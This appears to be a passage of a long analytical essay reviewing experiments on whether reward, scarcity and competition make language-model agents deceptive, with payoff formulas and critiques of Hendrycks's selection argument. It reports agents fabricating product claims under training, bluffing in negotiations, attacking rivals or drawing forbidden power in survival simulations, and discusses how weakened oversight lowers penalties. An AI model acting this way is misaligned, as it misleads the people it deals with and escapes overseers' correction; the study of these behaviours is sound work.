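In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry draws a more reassuring conclusion from the models' origins in human text. Following the AI-safety researcher Séb Krier, he argues that apparent deception largely continues a narrative. A model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say, and this serves no interest of the model's own. Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce functional deception without intent, but expects it to look different from this. Deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness would have to be heritable and increase fitness in the environment where selection actually takes place.

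Boudry and Krier plausibly explain where many deceptive outputs come from, and their account is a good reason to be careful with tests that put a model into a dramatic story. But a mutation doesn't serve an interest when it first appears either, and whether it becomes an adaptation depends on what happens afterwards. Similarly, if a reward favours misleading outputs, training makes them more common, whether the first one came from a novel, a sales manual or chance. The requirement of many generations also applies only to selection, since a single training run can change how often a model deceives.

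If a model is only continuing a narrative, rewarding it for success should not change how often it makes false claims in the same situation. If reward strengthens deception, the rate should rise during training. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing the same model on the same task before and after training.

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, made such a comparison with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social-media posts from news articles. A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. Then 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

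El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the losing message. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the audience members had thought of both messages.

Rejection fine-tuning comes close to selection among outputs. Suppose that a share x of the messages contains a false claim and that such a message beats an honest one with probability q. Among the winners, the share is then

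x + x(1 − x)(2q − 1)

This is a discrete form of the replicator equation, with 2q − 1 as the payoff advantage. A model that learns to match the winners will make more false claims if q is above one half and fewer if q is below one half.

After training, El and Zou had each model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per setting. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation of the product in one setting and for disinformation in the other two.

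| Setting | Model | Win rate above 50%, in points (rejection fine-tuning / text feedback) | False claims before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
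| Social media | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions involved Llama on social media, where training made the posts more popular and more accurate. Populist rhetoric in the election statements also increased with both models and both methods.

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports these results as relative increases, which makes them look larger. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama with text feedback. The largest relative rise in sales misrepresentation, 57 per cent for Qwen, was from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen, and Qwen's sales barely improved in that case.

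False claims also explain little of the models' success. After Llama was trained with text feedback, GPT-4o flagged 2.60 per cent of its sales pitches as containing false claims. Even if all of these had won their comparisons, they would have raised a 50 per cent win rate by only 1.3 points, but the actual gain was 5.9 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as a livelier style.

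This suggests that at least some of the false claims are a correlated trait, one that changes because selection acts on another trait linked to it. El and Zou point out that a single reward for a whole text reinforces its bad parts along with its good ones. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After text feedback, the pitch described soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description. The detail may have attracted customers, or the model may have learned to write vivid descriptions and invented facts to fill them. In another case, a post raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80, which looks more like an error than a way of winning readers.

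The simulated customers also never received the product, so they could not discover that the case was not silicone. In the payoff condition, this means r could not fall through experience and p was zero. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. In their test with human readers, people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carries over to human readers, though they did not receive the product either.

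When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, sales misrepresentation still increased, by 18 per cent on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and the average rise in social-media disinformation shrank from 71 to 9 per cent. The effect therefore depends partly on how the audience is simulated.

In a shorter experiment in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, 50 steps of GRPO made no statistically clear difference to the rate of lying. It rose by two percentage points with a reward that favoured the company and fell by two with a reward for honesty. The model lied in about half of the cases before training, and the policy gradient changes behaviour fastest at that rate, so the small change can't be explained by lies being rare. More likely, lies earned little extra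 reward or 50 steps were too few.

Together, these experiments provide moderate evidence that rewarding success can make a model produce more false claims than it learned to from text, but much weaker evidence that those claims cause the success.

### Agents that learned to say nothing

Earlier experiments with gradient training mostly led to silence or noise. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to divide up peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew how much it valued each item, but not how much its partner did. The agents could exchange strings of initially meaningless symbols, and they learned with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

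Agents that each received only their own reward did not use the symbols effectively. They achieved 75 per cent of the highest possible joint reward with messages and 77 per cent without them, and they mostly sent one repeated symbol. Agents that shared a reward reached 99 per cent with messages and 95 per cent without. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, describes similar failures among self-interested agents in other games.

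*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) varied the conflict of interest more precisely. A sender knew its own target, a point on a circle, and sent one symbol to a receiver, which then chose a point. The receiver's target lay a fixed angle away from the sender's, and each agent lost more the further the chosen point was from its own target. Their interests ranged from identical at 0 degrees to directly opposed at 180 degrees.

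Messages became less informative as the angle grew, and at 120 degrees and above they carried almost no information. Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk predicts this pattern, but here agents reached it by learning, without the perfect reasoning the theory assumes.

In a variant where the message was a number instead of a symbol, the receivers often worked out their own target from the message, even when the sender would have done better by staying silent. Conflict can therefore also lead a sender to reveal more than is in its interest.

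Noukhovitch and colleagues also repeated Cao and colleagues' negotiation game but could not reproduce the result for free messages, despite help from the original researchers. In their version, the agent that moved first took most of the items whether or not the agents could send messages. To find out why, they let each agent choose which parts of its proposal to reveal. The agent that moved second tried to communicate, while the first mover hid everything. The first mover benefited from this concealment because it would have lost its advantage in an open exchange of proposals. When the researchers changed the rules so that both agents did badly without communication, both learned to use the messages.

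Lying was hardly possible in these games, since a symbol without a meaning cannot be false. A deceiver needs a receiver that already believes something about the signal. The robots' light came to indicate food by accident, because robots that gathered at the food lit it up before any of them had evolved to signal. A language model's words have meanings from the start, and a receiver trained on human text has some reason to believe them.

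Later experiments with language models have accordingly found both more useful communication and more deception. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models claimed parts of a limited supply. Under competitive conditions, their joint efficiency was 18.0 per cent without talk and 63.2 per cent with it. The models still shared an interest in keeping their combined claims within the supply, and did so in 21.8 per cent of rounds without talk and 69.5 per cent with it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which evaluated and fine-tuned bargaining agents, reports strategic deception and warns that the same could happen outside the laboratory when developers train agents to maximize financial gain.

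The clearest example is the bargaining agent that Liu and colleagues trained. The agent, built on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, was a buyer with a secret budget that haggled over Amazon products with a seller that had a secret cost. Its reward was the share of the gap between cost and budget that it kept, or 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget. The reward did not depend on honesty or on how the seller fared.

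During training, the buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and many negotiations failed as a result. It then made more moderate offers, and finally lower ones again, but with enough persuasion to close about 90 per cent of possible deals. On products it had not seen in training, its average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77.

Liu and colleagues show two negotiations over the same bottle of cologne, both with a buyer whose budget was $56. Before training, the buyer offered $50 and then told the seller that $56 was its maximum. After training, it opened at $10 and later offered $30, saying "I can go no higher." The seller noted in its private reasoning that the buyer had capped its offer at $30, and accepted.

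Liu and colleagues call this persuasion, but it fits the functional definition of deception because the statement was false, it gave the seller a wrong belief about the buyer's limit, and the buyer was rewarded for the lower price that resulted. People who haggle expect such bluffs, though, and may not think of them as lies. The trained buyer also concealed its budget, which it had previously revealed. One pair of conversations does not show how often the buyer bluffed, or how much of its higher reward came from bluffing.

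The seller also bluffed, saying it could not go below $30 although its cost was $23.24. It used the same Qwen model without the bargaining training, so the model could already bluff before anyone rewarded it for a good price.

### What survives the change of mechanism

The payoff condition applies to gradient training almost unchanged. Under both selection and gradient training, a behaviour with a higher payoff than the alternatives becomes more common, whether or not the agent understands why. If misleading others increases the reward a designer has set, we can reasonably expect training to make it more common. The size of the increase depends on how often the model already deceives and how long training lasts.

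Gradient training doesn't require a population of competing variants, because a single model that deceives only some of the time provides enough variation. This makes the argument easier to apply to AI in one respect. Developers can produce in a single training run the kind of deception that took the robots dozens of generations to evolve, and they start with a model that has already learned from people how to lie.

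The argument is much weaker in another respect. In nature, competition for food is also the process that changes the animals. An AI agent's competition in a market is usually separate from its training, and only training changes its weights. Ten thousand sales agents competing for the same customers will not become more deceptive through gradient training unless someone trains them on the results.

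AI agents can also change without gradient training. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) changed the behaviour of a population of language-model agents by copying and varying the prompts of the successful ones, without altering any weights.

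## Scarcity written into the task, and scarcity that is real

Food in a forest is scarce whether or not a monkey knows it. For an AI agent, a shortage may be a feature of its training environment, a statement in its prompt, or a real limit on something like money or computing time. Most experiments on AI agents and scarcity state the shortage in the prompt, so they are weak evidence about the effects of scarcity in training or in real markets.

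Scarcity in the training environment can have a lasting effect on an agent. The evolved robots' scores depended on winning a place at the food, and those of El and Zou's sales models depended on being chosen by customers, so any behavior that helped them win became more common.

Describing a shortage in a prompt does not change the model's weights. A model told that food is running out draws on what it has already learned, including human stories about famine and the training its developers gave it in how to treat others. Its response shows how it tends to act when it reads about scarcity, but not that scarcity produced the tendency.

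Real limits apply whatever the prompt says. A client who signs with one supplier turns the others away, and a person can read only so many messages in a day. But an agent with fixed weights can respond to such a limit only if it finds out about the limit, and later agents change only if someone trains or selects them on the results. Agents that pay for their own computing are more directly exposed to real limits.

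### Removing the conflict without adding supply

In the payoff condition, s is the share of the resource that a truthful sender loses to the receiver. If s is zero, the condition becomes

−w·r·t − p·c > 0

which is false as long as none of these quantities is negative. Misleading the receiver then gains nothing, however valuable the resource is. The exception is an agent rewarded for finishing ahead of its rivals. Its w is negative, so it benefits from a rival's wasted errand even when there is plenty for everyone.

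For any w below 1, misleading pays only if the contested share exceeds

s* = (p·c + w·r·t) / (r·V·(1 − w))

With the earlier numbers, the threshold s* is 0.1 for an indifferent sender and about 0.19 for one with a weight of 0.3. If the resource is worth 100 instead of 10, the indifferent sender's threshold falls to 0.01. Reducing the overlap between agents therefore gives little protection when the stakes are high, and removing it altogether is much safer.

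Designers can often lower s without increasing the supply. Suppose two agents can each use up to four hours of computing time. If ten hours are available, neither takes anything the other would have used, and s is zero. If only six are available and the agents split them equally, an agent that tells the other about the computer gets three hours instead of four. It loses a quarter of its time, so s is 0.25. A rule that reserves three of the six hours for each agent brings s back to zero, because an agent then gets three hours whether or not it tells the other.

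Such a rule wastes computer time when one agent has little to do. If the designers instead allocate hours according to need, agents can compete for them by exaggerating their needs in their applications. Designers also can't control how resources outside their own system are allocated, such as a contract for which another company's agent is bidding.

### Agents told that they could die

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, modelled on an older simulation called Sugarscape. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and each food source provided 50. Masumori and Ikegami told the agents in the prompt that they would die if their energy ran out, and that they could share energy or kill other agents and take theirs, but did not give them a goal.

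When food was available, agents often shared energy, although GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash occasionally attacked. To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50 per cent, and the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model.

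The abstract reports attack rates above 80 per cent in "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not change. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it largely disappeared when the model was told it was playing a game. But neither version involved real food, and a simpler reading is that the model responds to the kind of story it seems to be in.

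The study measured attacks and sharing, but not deception. The attackers it quotes were open about their plans, and one told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The grid had no food, so the agents had no food source to hide or lie about. The agents kept notes for three steps, but their weights never changed, so they learned nothing lasting.

The DECIDE-SIM simulation in *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) is a better test of the effect of supply because it used the same prompt at three supply levels. Four copies of one model each lost a unit of power per turn for 13 turns, and any copy that ran out shut down permanently. The copies could draw on a shared battery or take ten units at a time from a grid. The prompt included a warning that the grid powered hospitals and homes and a ban on using it, but it also set survival as each agent's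 primary goal.

Each of the four agents needed 12.5 units of power to last the game. Under scarcity, each started with 10 units and the battery held another 10, just enough for all four if they shared it equally. Each agent and the battery started with 15 units under moderate supply and 30 under abundant supply, so no agent needed extra power at either level. Mohammadi and Yavari tested eleven models, with ten runs at each level.

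| Model | Grid use per run, abundant supply | Moderate supply | Scarcity | Agents surviving under scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
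| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |

Scarcity made some models behave worse. Qwen 2.5 72B used the grid 59 per cent more often under scarcity than under abundance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash used it 46 per cent more often. But six of the eleven models did not change significantly, and the differences between models were much larger than the differences between supply levels. The four o4-mini agents still spent about half their turns taking forbidden power when they had more than twice the power they needed.

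Much of the increase also came before any agent was short. Gemini 2.0 Flash's grid use rose by 9.6 from abundant to moderate supply, but by only 1.7 from moderate supply to scarcity. In a log that Mohammadi and Yavari quote, one Gemini agent called 16 units "dangerously low" on the fifth turn, when it needed at most nine to reach the end. The agents seem to have reacted more to a falling number and a prompt about survival than to an actual shortage.

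DECIDE-SIM measured theft from people outside the game. The grid was unlimited, so an agent that used it took nothing from the other three and had no reason to hide it from them. The researchers counted the agents' messages but did not check whether they were true. They also did not train the agents. In one variant they reduced grid use by feeding simulated guilt back to the agents as text, but this changed only what the agents read.

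*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did count deception. A robot controlled by a language model shared an isolated town with its human owner and another person, each with 15 units of food and no prospect of more. The humans were simulated, and by default GPT-4o made their decisions. The prompt said that avoiding death was always the top priority and that one could rob or steal.

In three runs per model, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.67 deceptive acts per run, or two in total, and the other four models committed none. Most of DeepSeek-R1's recorded violations were spying, which averaged 3.67 per run. The main experiment had no version with plentiful food, so it does not measure the effect of scarcity.

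The agents may not have been short of food. A character needed three units a day to stay healthy, so 15 units should have lasted five days. The robots died after 1.3 to 3.3 days on average, with 8 to 12 units uneaten. They starved because they planned their meals badly, and taking a neighbour's food would not have helped.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave the robot no food, its owner ten units and the other person 100, and examined only the robot's plan for the first day. DeepSeek-R1's ten plans contained 36 violations, including 17 of stealing and three of deception. The o4-mini plans contained two, both of stealing. Adding a one-paragraph instruction to behave ethically reduced both totals to zero, even though the robot had no food. As in the main experiment, the researchers did not train the models on the outcomes.

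### Sharing a fixed capacity

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) cites real limits on energy, bandwidth and computing power as the reason for its experiment, but the experiment was a game played for points. In each round, three or four agents independently decided whether to request a unit from a system that could supply one or two. If the requests stayed within capacity, agents that had asked gained a point and those that had held back lost one. If the requests exceeded capacity, the points were reversed.

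Larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent, although the two groups also differed in other ways. Agents that requested a unit at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, would have overloaded it less often. With three agents and one unit, for example, the chance of two or more requests would be 7/27, or 25.9 per cent. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to similar reasoning, because agents that see the same history and draw the same conclusion all make their requests at once.

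This was overuse, and the agents could not deceive each other because they could not communicate. No agent could die, and an agent that lost a round played the next one. The agents saw the results of the previous five to ten rounds and could adjust to them, but their weights stayed fixed. If they had been able to talk, a false announcement could have helped the agent that made it, since convincing the others that it will request a unit may deter them from requesting one.

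*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes a similar game in which the researchers did vary the supply. Seven agents competed for one to six units, with 20 repetitions of 500 rounds at each supply level. The scores again depended only on who took a unit and who held back.

### False reports among agents with the same goal

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues measured deception while supplies ran down. Their GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources around a simulated settlement and could send one another any message. The prompts described the agents' goals as part of a story and did not mention deception or strategy. The goals were fully aligned, competitive or mixed, depending on the condition. They collected 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round.

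Fully aligned agents deceived in 28.65 per cent of their messages, compared with 21.65 per cent for competitive agents and 19.31 per cent for mixed groups. If competition for scarce resources drives deception, the competitive agents should have deceived most.

Part of the explanation is that competitive agents stopped talking and hoarded what they found. A rate per message leaves out every occasion on which an agent says nothing. Suppose an aligned agent and a competitive agent each have 100 opportunities to mislead a companion, but the aligned agent sends 90 messages and the competitive agent sends 30. At the rates above, the aligned agent would send about 26 deceptive messages and the competitive agent six or seven. When Shi and colleagues counted deception per opportunity instead of per message, the gap between aligned and competitive agents widened from 0.65 to 2.22 standard deviations.

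Among competitive agents, rounds of premeditated deception outnumbered rounds of impulsive deception by about four to one, and among aligned agents the ratio was roughly reversed. In 61 to 93 per cent of premeditated rounds, the agent withheld information and sent no deceptive message. Concealment was also the main response of the evolved robots and of the bargaining agents that hid their proposals. Counting only false messages would miss most premeditated deception and could make competitive agents look more honest than they were.

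The false messages from aligned agents are harder to explain. Agents that fully share their companions' goals have a weight w of 1 and gain nothing by misleading them. In *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis that includes this study, Shi (2026) classifies messages by checking them against a log of the agents' discoveries. A researcher can use such a log to tell that a report was false, but not that the sender benefited. Language models also invent details when nobody is competing with them, so some of the 28.65 per cent is probably error, which the functional definition of deception excludes.

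Scarcity may still play a part. Fabrication became two to seven times as common between early and late rounds, as the settlement's supplies ran down, and Shi's thesis concludes that deception is more closely related to resource scarcity than to goal alignment. However, the three conditions differed in the agents' goals, not in the supply. Late rounds also came after longer conversations and left less time for others to discover a lie, so timing alone could explain some of the increase.

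Even if the shortage caused the fabrication, it can't have done so in the way the evolutionary argument describes, because fully aligned agents have no rivals. Shi discusses pressure as a substitute for incentives, meaning roughly that a worsening situation can lead agents to make false reports even when nobody benefits. That would be a reason to worry about AI agents in a crisis, but not evidence that they learn to lie through competition.

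### Different rates of deception under the same scarcity

A conflict of interest can exist without any shortage. In *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, announcing their moves before making them. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. The thesis gives the rates for groups in which all five agents used the same model:

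| Game | What the agents have in common | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Farol Bar | A bar with limited room | 49.3% | 98.6% | 36.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | A stock that overuse depletes | 74.2% | 10.2% | 53.8% |
| Diner's Dilemma | A restaurant bill, split equally | 96.7% | 98.4% | 26.7% |
| Weakest Link | A payoff set by the lowest contribution | 15.3% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

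The bar and the commons are both contests over something limited, yet the rates there range from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. GPT-5.2 broke its word most often in the Diner's Dilemma, where nothing is scarce. Each diner orders a cheap or an expensive meal and everyone splits the bill, so each benefits when the others choose the cheap one. In the Weakest Link game, where the players' interests largely coincide, all three models were fairly reliable. Scarcity matters to the argument because it makes one agent's gain another's loss, but a badly designed rule for splitting a bill can have the same effect.

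Some of these broken announcements may be changes of mind, as in the sustainability game described earlier. That game is also a weak test of whether supply affects lying. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* reports a consistent pattern across three sizes of the initial common stock. When agents could see how much stock was left, they used it up more slowly and lied less. But they lied mainly about attacks on one another, so changing the common stock did not directly change what an agent could gain by lying.

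*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation of an animal that has found food. Four agents had to choose among four rooms, three with food and one called the death room. An agent alone in a food room scored two points, two agents sharing one scored one point each, and three or more scored nothing. Entering the death room cost a point. Only one agent knew which room was the death room, and the others did not know that anyone had been told.

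The informed agent benefits if a rival enters the death room. When all four agents avoid it, at least two must share a food room. If they spread out as well as possible and chance decides who shares, each can expect 1.5 points. If one goes to the death room, the other three can each have a food room and score two. The contested amount is therefore half a point out of two, so s is 0.25. An informed agent could also score two points honestly, by warning the others and persuading them to leave it a room of its own.

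Casey and colleagues tested eight recent models, each in 49 runs as the informed agent. They classified the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73 per cent of all runs. Rates ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Their definition of deception includes withholding information, which was Grok 4.6's most common behaviour, at 69 per cent of its runs. Claude Opus 5 was more active, proposing the death room to another agent in 90 per cent of its runs.

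The researchers then changed what the agents knew but kept the food and the scores the same. When they told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. In the payoff condition, r had probably fallen, because the others now had a reason to ask questions and to distrust silence. When the researchers instead told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, only one model's behaviour changed much. That warning raised t, the harm to a rival, which should deter any agent that gives its rivals' losses much weight.

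The agents in Four Bridges did not learn from one run to the next, so the experiment shows their existing tendencies, not what they would learn from scarcity. It shows that models can deceive readily over a contested resource without being told to, and that they can deceive much less in the same contest when the other agents know that someone has the information.

### An experiment that varies only the contested share

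None of these studies isolates scarcity as a cause of deception. Masumori and Ikegami changed the number of agents and their starting energy along with the food. Mohammadi and Yavari held the prompt constant but measured theft from a grid that the agents did not compete over. In Shi and colleagues' simulation, supplies fell as time passed. The Energy Society varied the number of jobs separately from the agents' goals but did not measure whether the agents' advice was deceptive.

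A clean test would keep the agents, their information and their reward the same and vary only s. Four Bridges would need little alteration. The informed agent would still know which room to avoid, an agent alone with food would still score two points, and the death room would still cost a point. Only the loss from sharing food would change:

| Points for each of two agents sharing a room | Expected score if all four avoid the death room | s |
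|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.125 |
| 1 (the existing rule) | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The penalty for three or more agents in a room would have to shrink with s and disappear when s is zero. The rest of the game's description would stay the same, including the name of the death room. The researchers would count false statements and silences separately for each run, so that an agent could not lower its rate of deception by saying less.

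If the models deceive because the food is contested, deception should be rare when s is zero and increase with s. If the rate stays the same as s increases, the models are probably responding to something else, such as the secret information or the sinister name of the room. A model might also misread the scores, so the researchers should check that it understands that sharing does not lower its score when s is zero.

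This would test how existing models respond to scarcity. To find out whether scarcity makes models more deceptive, the researchers would have to train copies of one model at each value of s, rewarding each copy for its own points, and then test all the copies under the same rules. For an indifferent agent that faces no penalty, the advantage of misleading is r·s·V, which is zero when sharing is free (s = 0) and twice as large at s = 0.25 as at s = 0.125. If the copies start with the same rate of deception, the simple policy gradient described earlier would at first increase that rate twice as fast at s = 0.25 as at s = 0.125, and would not increase it at all at s = 0.

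## Developer oversight and the comparison with animal breeding

The argument from scarcity to deception assumes that nobody outside the competition corrects deceivers. But AI developers test models before release, penalize false statements in training, and retrain or withdraw models that misbehave. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over whether this oversight makes AI development more like dog breeding, in which people decide which animals reproduce, or more like evolution in the wild.

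In the payoff condition, oversight is the expected penalty p·c. With the earlier numbers, deception stops paying for an indifferent sender (w = 0) once p exceeds 0.4. In general, p has to exceed

p* = r·s·V / c

This threshold rises with the value of the resource. If the resource is worth 20 instead of 10, p* is 0.8. If it is worth more than 25, the sender expects to gain more than the penalty of 5, so even certain punishment won't deter it unless overseers impose a larger penalty.

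To change an agent's behavior, a penalty also has to reach the process that shapes the agent. If a court fines a company for what its AI sales agent said, and the agent runs on a model with fixed weights, its behavior won't change until somebody retrains the model, rewrites its prompt or replaces it.

Developers can also stop a deceptive agent from spreading. Suppose clients want 125 copies of a deceptive sales agent for every 100 of the honest version. If the developer finds and withdraws a share p of the deceptive copies, they become less common relative to the honest ones when 1.25 × (1 − p) is below 1, or when p exceeds 0.2. Developers can therefore keep a trait from spreading even when clients favor agents that have it, as long as the developers can recognize the trait and want to remove it.

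### Competition among developers as natural selection

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that people will have less of this control than they expect. The premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

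Hendrycks bases the first premise on Lewontin's conditions. AI agents will differ from one another, because armies, companies and private users want different things. New agents will resemble older ones, because developers modify existing systems, reuse training data and imitate their rivals. Some agents will spread further than others, as successful products do. None of this requires an AI system to reproduce. The Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes over time, requires only that each version resemble the one before.

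Hendrycks's case that competition favours deception depends on the rules that companies give their agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law. A less scrupulous company tells its agent only to avoid getting caught, or to accept the risk when the fines are smaller than the profits. Hendrycks expects the second agent to do better because it has the extra option of breaking the law when that is profitable, even if it seldom does.

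The looser rule is the payoff condition with w = 0. An agent that follows it lies when r·s·V exceeds p·c and otherwise tells the truth. If it estimates the penalty correctly, it never does worse than an agent that always tells the truth. How much better it does depends on oversight. If the expected penalty outweighs the gain on every occasion, the two agents behave alike and competition favours neither.

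The argument also leaves out how customers respond. A buyer who knows that an agent cannot lie has reason to believe what it says, so the honest agent may win business that an agent able to lie would lose. But it has this advantage only if buyers can tell the two apart.

Hendrycks points out that an AI system can also spread by merely appearing useful, since people who rate its answers reward what they believe to be right. Suppose evaluators choose between two agents. One has a real usefulness of 6 but makes itself look like a 7, and the other has a real usefulness of 4 but looks like an 8. The evaluators keep the second, less useful agent. A test that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, such as checking whether a program runs correctly, would favour the first.

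Competition may weaken oversight too. Hendrycks expects companies to check an agent's work carefully at first, then stop for the sake of efficiency after months or years without needing to correct it. This would lower p in the payoff condition. As historical evidence, Hendrycks contrasts chess programs such as Deep Blue, which followed rules that people could inspect, with today's systems, which developers don't fully understand. That change makes deception harder to detect, but it doesn't show that competition made AI systems more deceptive.

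An early reply, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), objected that Hendrycks drew extreme conclusions from a verbal argument, and asked for a formal model of the kind that economists and evolutionary biologists use. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents one, in which human and AI populations interact. Behaviour that benefits people somewhat reduces AI systems' immediate reproduction, but it may also strengthen people's capacity to support them. Mutual benefit alone does not make selection favour such behaviour in the model, presumably because a system that contributes nothing can receive the same support. But selection can favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour when the mixture grows faster in the long run than either would alone. In this model, natural selection need not produce the thoroughly selfish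 systems that Hendrycks predicts, though it doesn't guarantee helpful ones either.

### Who decides what gets copied

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces, which places a process by how closely it resembles the clearest cases of natural selection on several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals are copied, how smoothly success varies with small changes, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck.

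AI development differs from the clearest cases of evolution in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers can make large changes at once, whereas evolution mostly proceeds by small ones. People also guide both the changes and the selection of which systems survive, and they can foresee some of the consequences. Boudry and Friederich consider human guidance of selection the most important difference.

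The borrowing does little to help their case. It can make a profitable trick spread faster, because a company can copy a rival's misleading sales pitch without discovering it independently. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares AI systems that might take in useful code to bacteria, which can become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes that quite different bacteria have already evolved.

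Human choice matters much more. Biologists usually define domestication by control over reproduction, and dog breeders have used that control to produce many meek and obedient breeds, often by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. The dogs met Lewontin's conditions, since they varied, passed on their traits and reproduced at different rates, but the result was the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions by using a minimal definition of natural selection, which covers dog breeding, to argue that AI systems will evolve, and then drawing a conclusion that holds only when nobody guides the selection.

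This is a sound objection to any argument that goes straight from Lewontin's conditions to deception. For example, the evolved robots' signals became honest or misleading depending on how the researchers grouped the robots and chose the parents. But control over reproduction doesn't guarantee a good result, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge with the example of an army that selects its AI systems for lethality. The army controls the systems' reproduction completely, so they are domesticated, but they aren't safe.

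Boudry and Friederich use aviation to argue that competition can push breeders towards safety. Airlines compete partly on safety, and accidents can ruin them. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am and led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich attribute this pressure to consumer preferences, regulation and liability laws. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque.

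Deception is easier to hide than a plane crash, which weakens the comparison. An airline cannot hide a crash, so p is close to 1, and it also loses its own aircraft. The victim of a successful lie may never notice it, and may even recommend the product to others.

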